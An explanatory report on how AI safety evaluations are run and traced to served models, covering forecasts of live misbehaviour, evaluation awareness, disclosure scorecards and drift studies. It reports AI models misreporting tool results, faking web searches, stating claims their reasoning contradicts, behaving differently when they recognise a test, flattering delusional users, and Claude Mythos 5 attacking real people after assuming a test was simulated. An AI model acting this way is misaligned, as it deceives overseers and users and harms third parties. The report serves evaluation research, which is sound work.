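The comparison does not show how many abusive images both tools missed. Reviewers normally see only flagged images, and because abusive images are rare, they would have to check a very large random sample of the unflagged ones to find the misses. Recall is much easier to measure offline, on images with known labels. A card for a classifier therefore needs both kinds of evaluation.

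The partner companies reported different measures. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, which measures precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures recall. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which also depends on the company's rules for banning people. A reader can't rank these results against each other or assume that another website would get the same ones.

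The card's most worrying finding is a gap in detection between racial groups. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. The miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore about 38.7%, two and a half to four times the rate for the others. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier protects Black children less well.

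Margaret Mitchell, who led the work on the original model card template, co-wrote that review. She and her colleagues found the information on the trade-off between precision and recall useful, because organisations can use it to choose a threshold and decide when a person should check an image. They also valued the demographic results and the discussion of limitations. ROOST adds that OpenAI openly reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and states that it has not tested the classifier on video.

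The reviewers also found gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate why the detection rates differ and show that it has improved them. They object that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. They can't tell whether competing classifiers are better, because the other developers publish no cards. ROOST wants independent benchmarks that run the same tests on different classifiers, and OpenAI calls for these in its card too.

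These reviewers are not completely independent of OpenAI. ROOST's software has included the classifier since launch, and Camille François of ROOST co-wrote the review with Mitchell. Both reviews still report the weak results.

The card has no heading for retraining or later versions. A website that used these results to choose its threshold would need to recheck that threshold after an update, and would benefit from knowing when to expect one.

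### Forecasts checked against live use

A developer can check an offline evaluation directly by using it to predict live failure rates, then comparing the prediction with the rates measured after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for models in the GPT-5 series.

The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another language model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or claiming to have finished a task when it had not. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, then ran the same checks on its replies to real users.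 Because the test conversations came from live use, their mix of requests should have been close to what the new model would face. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers compared this method with Challenging Prompts, a group of tests in OpenAI's system cards made up of real requests that caused earlier models to misbehave. The tests are therefore unrepresentative by design. In 13 cases, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

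Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. Every version of the model had a 0% failure rate on those prompts, so the test predicted no change. In live use, the failure rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1. The system cards for both models could correctly report perfect results even though failures in use, while still rare, had become much more common.

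The forecasts of exact rates were less consistent. These are six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Live rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
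| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting information as true when its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2 was very accurate, although the researchers made it after OpenAI released the model. The forecast for the browser trick was too low by a factor of 21.

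Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between the predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast of no change would probably correlate well too. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the no-change forecast on 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better on average. It was more useful in the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast in eight of them.

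To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own live use. For the behaviours with the largest forecasting errors, most of the error remained. Because the requests now came from live use, the remaining error had to come from the test environment. Without it, the largest forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, and they have since addressed this. A developer can therefore test the deployed weights on real requests and still get inaccurate results if the serving configuration is different.

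The live rates also changed under the same model name. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from system prompt updates and other adjustments that OpenAI made during that time.

The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than Challenging Prompts is weaker than the figures on direction suggest. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release, then improved their method and registered new forecasts on April 20. By then people were using the model, but the researchers had not looked at the live results. The March forecasts were not significantly better than those from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13), while the April forecasts were (p = 0.006). After the researchers corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts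 look worse, the advantage was borderline (p = 0.047), and they do not describe it as confirmed.

The study also left out business customers, the API, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. Developers still need adversarial tests for rare but catastrophic failures, even though those tests are poor at predicting how often failures happen in everyday use.

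Tools make simulation harder because an agent's next step may depend on files or websites that have since changed. In a separate experiment with coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. A judge model compared each simulated session with the real one and picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to resources including the original session, the code and records of earlier tool responses.

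Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. This is enough for a rough independent check on a developer's model card, at least for chatbots.

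### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its offline failure rate will be misleading even if the test requests are representative of real use.

The request-mix formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 90% of offline cases, the developer will measure a failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of live conversations, the live rate will be 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.8%.

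Traditional tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py" were obvious clues. The experiment measured whether a model could spot a test when asked to look for one, not whether it would notice one while taking it.

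The researchers therefore also checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit mentions that it might be under evaluation. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Such mentions appeared in 1.2% of samples from one group of these tests and 26.8% from another, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in live use, which is a further advantage of building tests from real requests.

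*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 very often considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without changing its behaviour, so the finding does not establish that the test results were wrong, but it does make them harder to rely on.

Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for effects of test awareness on its behaviour. According to the blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found that this awareness shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became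 safer or more dangerous. Without such an estimate, readers don't know whether to adjust the reported failure rates up or down. A developer could get some evidence by running the same task twice, once made to look like a test and once like ordinary work.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, but it may also behave worse if it concludes that nothing it does is real. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly,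 that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning suggests that it thought it was in a simulation. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is weaker evidence, since the model may behave differently with real users.

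## Whether a published evaluation can be traced to the served model

Even an accurate, realistic test is of little use to customers who don't know which model the developer ran it on. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much companies disclose about changes to the models they serve. They also tried to trace each company's latest safety evaluation to the model its customers were using.

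### The chain of custody

Suppose a hospital uses a language model through an API and wants to rely on the safety results in the developer's system card. The card has to identify the exact snapshot the developer tested by an identifier that works in the API. "GPT-5" would not be enough, because it names a product line. The hospital must also be able to request that snapshot. If the developer has withdrawn it, nobody outside the company can repeat the tests. Finally, the hospital needs a way to confirm that its answers come from the snapshot it requested, in the configuration the developer tested.

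Abraham and Bucknall call the link between an evaluation and a served model a "chain of custody". Police use this term for the record they keep to prove that the sample a laboratory tested is the one officers collected.

The hardest step is confirming that the served model is the one that was evaluated. An API response usually includes the model's name, but the provider's software fills it in, and a customer can't check it against the weights, system prompt and filters in use. Repeating an old prompt can't confirm the match either. Some APIs let customers make a snapshot's answers more consistent, for example by setting the temperature to zero, but this doesn't stop the provider from replacing the snapshot.

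### What the scorecard found

The scorecard covers nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, which run models from several developers on their own servers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. It has 29 questions for the providers, about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement dates and safety evaluations, and four more for the hosts.

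One rater scored everything, using more than 270 pieces of evidence, each with a web address, a date and a quoted passage. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. Where every company scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples, so the zeros are probably more reliable than most other scores.

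| What is publicly available | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on changes in an existing model's behaviour | 4 or 3 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias reaches | 2 of 9 |
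| A safety evaluation that names the tested snapshot | 1 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

The paper's text puts the number of providers that publish notes on changed behaviour at four, but the score code beside it gives three. Either way, fewer than half of the companies publish these notes, while almost all announce new models.

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Anthropic states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate how dangerous a model could be, but those figures do not describe the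 model that customers get.

The zero for confirmation depends on how strictly one reads the question. Abraham and Bucknall's written definition requires only that an outsider can use public information to match an API response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it. Claude Opus 4.7 nearly meets this, since its identifier refers to a fixed snapshot and Anthropic states that it tested the released one. In their analysis, however, Abraham and Bucknall look for a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters match those in the evaluation, which no provider offers.

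They also found that no provider ties its usage policy to particular versions of a model. This seems less important, because if a policy applies to the whole service and has a date, a reader can work out which models it covered.

Total scores are a poor guide to whether an evaluation is traceable, because companies also earned points for other things, such as giving long notice before retiring a model. OpenAI had the most points, 23 out of 37, even though its evaluations did not name the tested snapshot. Cohere had 22 points but a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI (62.9% against 62.2%), because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The average was 16.4 points. Meta came last with 8, partly because its API was available only as a preview or through a waiting list for some of the study.

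People who use a chatbot instead of an API have even less information. None of the seven companies that offered both disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot used, and only Mistral included chatbot updates in its changelog for developers.

### GPT-5: good documentation, missing snapshots

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is detailed, but most of its results are hard to trace to the served model. They are for models that OpenAI labels gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, and neither label identifies a dated snapshot.

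A reader can make a good guess about which snapshot "gpt-5-thinking" refers to. OpenAI says in the card that API customers have direct access to the thinking model. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-5*, lists only one dated snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, which has the same date as the card. Abraham and Bucknall are right that the card doesn't specify the snapshot, but they somewhat overstate the difficulty of identifying it, since there is only one candidate.

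The larger problem is that the card combines results from different versions and settings. SecureBio's results are for a version of gpt-5-thinking dated July 13 and a "helpful-only" variant dated July 26. OpenAI used a "near-final version" to estimate how often the model deceived people in realistic conversations, and Microsoft's testers worked with several checkpoints (versions saved during training). OpenAI also ran its tests for severe risks at a higher verbosity setting than API customers could choose, and warned that verbosity can affect scores. In April 2026, more than eight months after the release, OpenAI added a section to the card on monitoring the reasoning of "GPT-5 Thinking", again without a snapshot name.

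The fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT, gpt-5-main, is harder to trace. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, API customers could reach ChatGPT's non-reasoning model, presumably gpt-5-main, through the name `gpt-5-chat-latest`. Requesting `gpt-5` with minimal reasoning returned a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* describes the chat model only as the snapshot "previously used in ChatGPT" and gives no date.

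Even if the card had named every snapshot, ChatGPT's users could not have been sure which one answered them. A router chose a model for each question, and OpenAI continuously retrained the router on signals such as when users switched models. ChatGPT also switched users to smaller models once they reached a usage limit.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) keeps this style of naming, with the label gpt-5.4-thinking. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes a newer alias for ChatGPT's Instant model. It explains that customers can use snapshots to keep a model's behaviour consistent, but the only snapshot it lists is the alias itself, `chat-latest`, and OpenAI regularly updates the model behind it.

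OpenAI could make its results much easier to trace by adding a column to each table with the snapshot and settings it used. An outside researcher would then know which snapshot to request, although the column would not prove which model customers were getting.

### deepseek-chat: one name, eleven models

DeepSeek, by contrast, announces which model each name reaches but often changes the model. Its *Change Log* records ten upgrades to the model behind `deepseek-chat` between May 17, 2024 and December 1, 2025. In April 2026 DeepSeek switched the name to V4-Flash and announced that it would discontinue the name in July.

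Some of the changes came close together. A researcher who began a two-week test of `deepseek-chat` on September 20, 2025, would have started with V3.1. DeepSeek switched the name to V3.1-Terminus on September 22 and to V3.2-Exp on September 29, so the researcher's results would have come from three models.

Abraham and Bucknall use `deepseek-chat` as an example of one name that referred to different models over time. The changes were not silent updates as Abraham and Bucknall define them, because DeepSeek published a version and a date for each one. A customer who kept dated records could later work out which model had answered. But the customer's software moved to each new model automatically, whether or not anyone had read DeepSeek's log.

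The log also contains much more information about capability than safety. In March 2025, DeepSeek reported that an upgrade had raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics test, from 39.6 to 59.4. None of the ten entries includes results from a safety test, so a customer could identify the new model and still not know whether it was as safe as the old one.

A version number in the name does not guarantee a fixed model either. When DeepSeek introduced `deepseek-v4-flash` in April 2026, the name pointed to a preview version. On July 31, DeepSeek put a retrained model behind it. On September 10, it retired that model and temporarily sent requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek presumably counts among the nine providers with versioned identifiers because of names like this, so that result is weaker evidence of fixed models than it appears.

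DeepSeek has since done the same with a new name, `deepseek-flash`, which it introduced on September 10 and switched to an updated model on October 17.

### Content hashes and numerical precision

A model may also differ between hosts. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not include them. Hosts may also retire a model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until September 10. The original developer's evaluation may therefore describe a different product from the one a host serves.

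Two hosts publish details that make tracing easier. Replicate identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short string that software calculates from the contents of a file or package. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and with a good method it is practically impossible to find two packages with the same hash. An evaluator can record the hash during a test and request the same version months later. Replicate keeps old versions available for this purpose.

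Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. This is true if Replicate runs the version it reports. Someone who can calculate the hash from both packages can confirm that they match, but an outsider who only sends requests over the internet has to trust that the server is running the package with the stated hash.

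A hash also covers only the files used to compute it. If the package includes the system prompt, editing the prompt will change the hash. But if a separate program adds the prompt or filters the answers, the company can change the prompt or the filter without changing the hash. A matching hash would then show that the weights had not changed, even though the model might refuse far more requests than before.

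Providers could extend the idea by publishing a second hash for the serving configuration. This would not reveal a confidential prompt, since nobody can reconstruct a long, unpredictable text from its hash. If the hash changed, customers could run their tests again, though they would not know what was different. If a company edits its configuration several times a day, the hash might change too often to be useful unless the company also explained which changes mattered.

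Together AI, the other example, publishes the numerical precision of the models it serves. Lower precision saves memory but can change a model's answers. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 at 4 bits. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Groq served the same model but did not disclose its precision, and neither did the other five hosts.

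Abraham and Bucknall conclude that companies could publish this information and choose not to. Their conclusion is convincing for precision, which takes one line to report. Hashes would be harder for a service like ChatGPT, where a router and several filters affect each answer, but a company could still publish a hash for each model behind the router.

Hosts that do better gain little on the scorecard. Together AI and Replicate each scored three out of four, as did every other host except Fireworks AI, which scored two.

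### When a provider should disclose a change

Better identifiers would help outsiders match a model to an evaluation, but someone still has to decide when a change calls for a new evaluation. Current rules use terms such as "material change" without defining them precisely. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

| Trigger | Examples of what would set it off | What the provider would do |
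|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools or computing budget | Record the change publicly within a fixed time |

The component trigger is probably the most useful, because it covers changes that model cards often omit and does not require anyone to measure behaviour. A company that rewrote its system prompt would have to log the change even if its tests found no effect.

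The other triggers need thresholds, which Abraham and Bucknall leave for others to calibrate. Suppose a regulator requires a new evaluation whenever refusals change by at least 2 percentage points on a set of 500 harmful requests. If the model has a 95% chance of refusing each one, two runs of an unchanged model will differ by that much about one time in six. Using 5,000 requests would almost eliminate these false alarms, but the test would cost ten times as much to run. A threshold of 5 points would also eliminate most of them, but a fall in refusals from 95% to 92% would then usually go undetected, even though the model would fail to refuse 60% more harmful requests.

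Small changes can also add up. If five updates in a row each reduce refusals by 1.5 points, none reaches a 2-point threshold, but refusals fall by 7.5 points in total. Providers should therefore compare each update with the last fully evaluated version, not just with the previous update.

The triggers also leave a gap because Abraham and Bucknall's list of components does not include the model's weights. A company would have to log a small edit to the system prompt but could retrain the model without announcing it, as long as the results stayed below both thresholds. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes a hypothetical case where this could matter. A start-up builds a mental health assistant on another company's model, and after an apparently routine update the assistant begins to give dubious advice that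 echoes what patients want to hear. Benchmark scores and refusals might barely change, and the drift trigger would help only if the fixed prompts included similar conversations. Adding the weights to the list would close this gap.

Providers may also learn to pass the tests without keeping the rest of the model's behaviour stable. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders a private set of them, but accept that neither would fully solve the problem. A fixed set can miss changes even if nobody is gaming it, as OpenAI's tests for extremist content did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

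A provider has to test an update to find out whether it has crossed a capability or drift threshold, so a company that makes many small updates would be testing constantly. A public log of every change might also be so long that customers would miss the important entries. Providers could log every change in a form that software can search, but notify customers directly only when a change affects safety or passes a threshold. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist the extra cost and loss of flexibility, but point out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already work under rules for disclosing and retesting changes.

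The triggers alone would not make a published evaluation traceable to the served model. A company could respond to every trigger with a thorough new evaluation of "gpt-5-thinking" without naming the snapshot. Any rule based on the triggers should also require the company to state the identifier that customers use in the API.

### Contracts that restrict outside testing

Outsiders could check some of these disclosures by testing the models themselves, but the providers' terms may discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. Abraham and Bucknall count the other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) because their terms restrict using the service to develop competing products, and a company could apply that restriction to benchmarking.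 Six is therefore an upper estimate of how many providers prohibit independent tests.

Companies that disclose more about their models do not always allow more outside testing. Cohere had the highest percentage on the scorecard. Together AI, the only host to disclose numerical precision, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

Abraham and Bucknall cite one case of enforcement, in which Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause about competing products. News reports at the time listed benchmarking among the concerns. OpenAI is one of Anthropic's main competitors, so the case is weak evidence that Anthropic would do the same to a university, and academics regularly publish tests of models from both companies. Still, a researcher who depends on an API account may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the provider if the provider could close the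 account.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. If the provider were notified before a test, it could give the tester's account a better configuration than other customers get. A strict ban on commercial purposes would exclude many testers with good reasons to run tests, such as a paid auditor or a software company choosing a model for a hospital.

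## Repeated tests of models served under the same name

No provider on the Silent Updates Scorecard gives customers a way to confirm which model answered them. But anyone with access can send the same requests on two dates and compare the answers. Researchers have done this since at least 2023, and their results give some idea of how quickly a model card can go out of date.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

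Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each version the same eight tasks, with the temperature at 0.1 to limit randomness. GPT-4's results changed a great deal in three months:

| What GPT-4 did | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified a number as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
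| Answered a sensitive question directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Gave an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Wrote code that ran as it stood and passed its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that passed once the researchers removed any extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Answered a medical licensing question correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 sometimes moved the other way. On the prime numbers, for example, it improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

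Many people concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, argues that the results show a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The code results support this. The June version put triple quotation marks around its code, which help a web page display it but stop it from running. With the marks removed, the June code passed more often than the March code, though the improvement could be partly luck because there were only 50 problems. The change would still have been a serious problem for a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically.

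The prime number test is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues first used only prime numbers. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so both seemed to be guessing. Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and composites, and the March version still got 84% right. These findings are compatible because the critics had excluded composites with a factor below 30, whereas more than half of the composites in the later test's range are even, and the March version could recognise even numbers. The June version still called almost every number composite, which scores about 50% on a balanced test. It had also stopped working through the problem, despite being prompted to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

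Both versions were dated snapshots that customers could request. The study therefore shows what could happen to a customer who asked for "GPT-4" and moved from one snapshot to the next, but not that OpenAI altered a fixed model.

### The drift statistic and its baseline

Chen and colleagues also used a simple measure of drift, which they called mismatch:

drift = requests whose outcome differs between the two dates ÷ requests sent on both dates

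This measure compares only final answers, so a reworded explanation does not count as a change. It can detect changes that average accuracy does not show. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by only 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% of its answers could have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4.0% from wrong to right.

A drift figure means little without a baseline, because most models' answers are partly random. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its survey opinions between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's opinions differed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Randomness therefore explains only a small part of the 27% change.

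Smaller differences need more care. Suppose a company sends 1,000 prompts to a model in January and again in March, and 9% of the outcomes differ. For a baseline, it sends a separate set of 1,000 prompts twice on the same day, and 7% differ. The 2-point gap looks like drift, but its standard error is:

√(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.4 to 4.4 points. It includes zero, so the gap is within sampling error at the 5% level. With 1,500 prompts in each set, the same percentages would give an interval that just excludes zero. The company can't conclude that the model stayed the same, either, because real drift of up to about 4 points would fit the data.

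The calculation treats every prompt as independent, so six rewordings of one question would not count as six prompts. A company that used the same prompts for both comparisons would need a paired test.

A same-day baseline may also be too low. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that identical requests can produce different results because a provider batches each one with other customers' requests and may send the next to a different chip. The mix of traffic presumably varies from day to day, so repeats over several days would give a fairer baseline. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures only this background variation, by running each prompt 20 or 30 times at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

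Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes calibrating a drift test in two steps. The tester first compares a model with itself, which should give a reading of zero, then causes a change of known strength and sees whether the test detects it. Kaplan caused this change by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The test could detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the AI judge that scored them, so asking more questions would help more than finding a better judge.

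One of the two models could reason before answering. When it did, it behaved normally even if three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful, and changed only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A provider that shortened a model's reasoning to save money could therefore expose a problem that earlier tests had missed. Kaplan also notes that none of the earlier studies of deployed models, including the one from 2023, states the smallest change it could have detected.

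### The same investment decisions a year later

The largest of these studies, *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), tested for bias by asking language models to act as a venture capitalist, decide whether to fund a start-up and name an amount in euros. The pitch was for an AI language-learning tool, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Half of the founders had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half at the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. In each run, a model judged each of the 216 possible founders 25 times, for a total of 5,400 decisions.

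The study made 248,400 calls over 13 months: 21,600 on September 14, 2025, 32,400 exactly a year later, and 194,400 on October 18 and 19, 2026. The October calls repeated the original pitch and added five new ones, so they also provided a five-week baseline.

Of the four models in the first wave, only OpenAI's `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. It funded every founder in both years but gave graduates of the elite universities more money, about €17,000 more in 2025 and €13,000 more in 2026. The prompt files were identical in both years, so the wording cannot explain the change.

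Facchini expresses the premium as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37 over the year and was 0.38 five weeks later, so the fall over the year was about ten times the change over five weeks. A premium for French names compared with white American names fell from 0.30 to zero. The premium for women rose from 0.18 to 0.22 and then returned to 0.18, so that change could easily be random.

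The evidence that the overall pattern changed is fairly strong. Facchini tested nine effects together, including those of gender, origin and university, and a change this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.005). The evidence about any one effect is much weaker. Each run had 5,400 decisions but only 36 names, and decisions about the same name are not independent. The fall in the elite premium is significant after correcting for the nine tests if the analysis counts every decision separately (p = 0.029), but not if it groups decisions by name (p = 0.585).

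For each of the four original models, Facchini also tested the successor that its provider offered in September 2026. The table shows how much more money, on average, each model gave to founders from the elite universities, counting a rejected founder as zero:

| Provider | Original model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 (GPT-4.1, in 2026) | €24,987 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google | €32,141 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | €21,051 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
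| DeepSeek | €31,421 (V3.1) | €75,055 (V4 Pro) |
| Mistral | €24,084 (Large 2411) | €19,691 (Large 2512) |

The overall pattern of the nine effects differed in every pair. For the elite premium, only DeepSeek's change was significant after correction for all the comparisons. Its older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its newer model funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who got money, the gap in amounts shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported that the bias had fallen.

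But the direction of the bias persisted. Elite founders had an advantage in all 16 runs with the original pitch, across five providers. In October, the advantage was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of six models and six pitches, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. A 2025 card reporting that a model favoured graduates of famous universities would still have been a good guide to the direction of its 2026 successor's bias, but not to the size of that bias.

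The study has important limits. The software did not record which model answered in the first wave, so the study identifies GPT-4.1 from the code that sent the requests. Only OpenAI's two models ran on the same day. The other three comparisons span a year, so their results may reflect other changes over that time as well as the new model. The study covers only one kind of decision, and Facchini developed its main theory after collecting the data from the first two waves.

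Each model also had only one repeat test after five weeks, which matters most for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under the same name, a statistically significant change, but one repeat isn't enough to tell whether the change was lasting or normal variation for this model. The premium for GPT-5.6 Sol halved over the same period, but it had already varied by almost as much between the first and second halves of its September run.

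### Sudden changes within weeks

Other researchers have found larger changes over shorter periods. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. Another language model played the user for 20 turns. Graders recorded harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting that the user seek help.

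The researchers reached GPT-5 through the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest`. In mid-August 2025 the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o behaved about the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that the method caused the difference. But each model had only 14 conversations on each date, an AI model graded this comparison, and the August results came from an existing benchmark.

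OpenAI may have deliberately caused the reversal with its October 3 update for people in distress, but Kirgis and colleagues do not establish that the alias changed that day. Before OpenAI published its comparison of the two versions later that month, a researcher could have observed the new behaviour without having this explanation.

Repeated tests through an API may also miss what chatbot users experience. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API.

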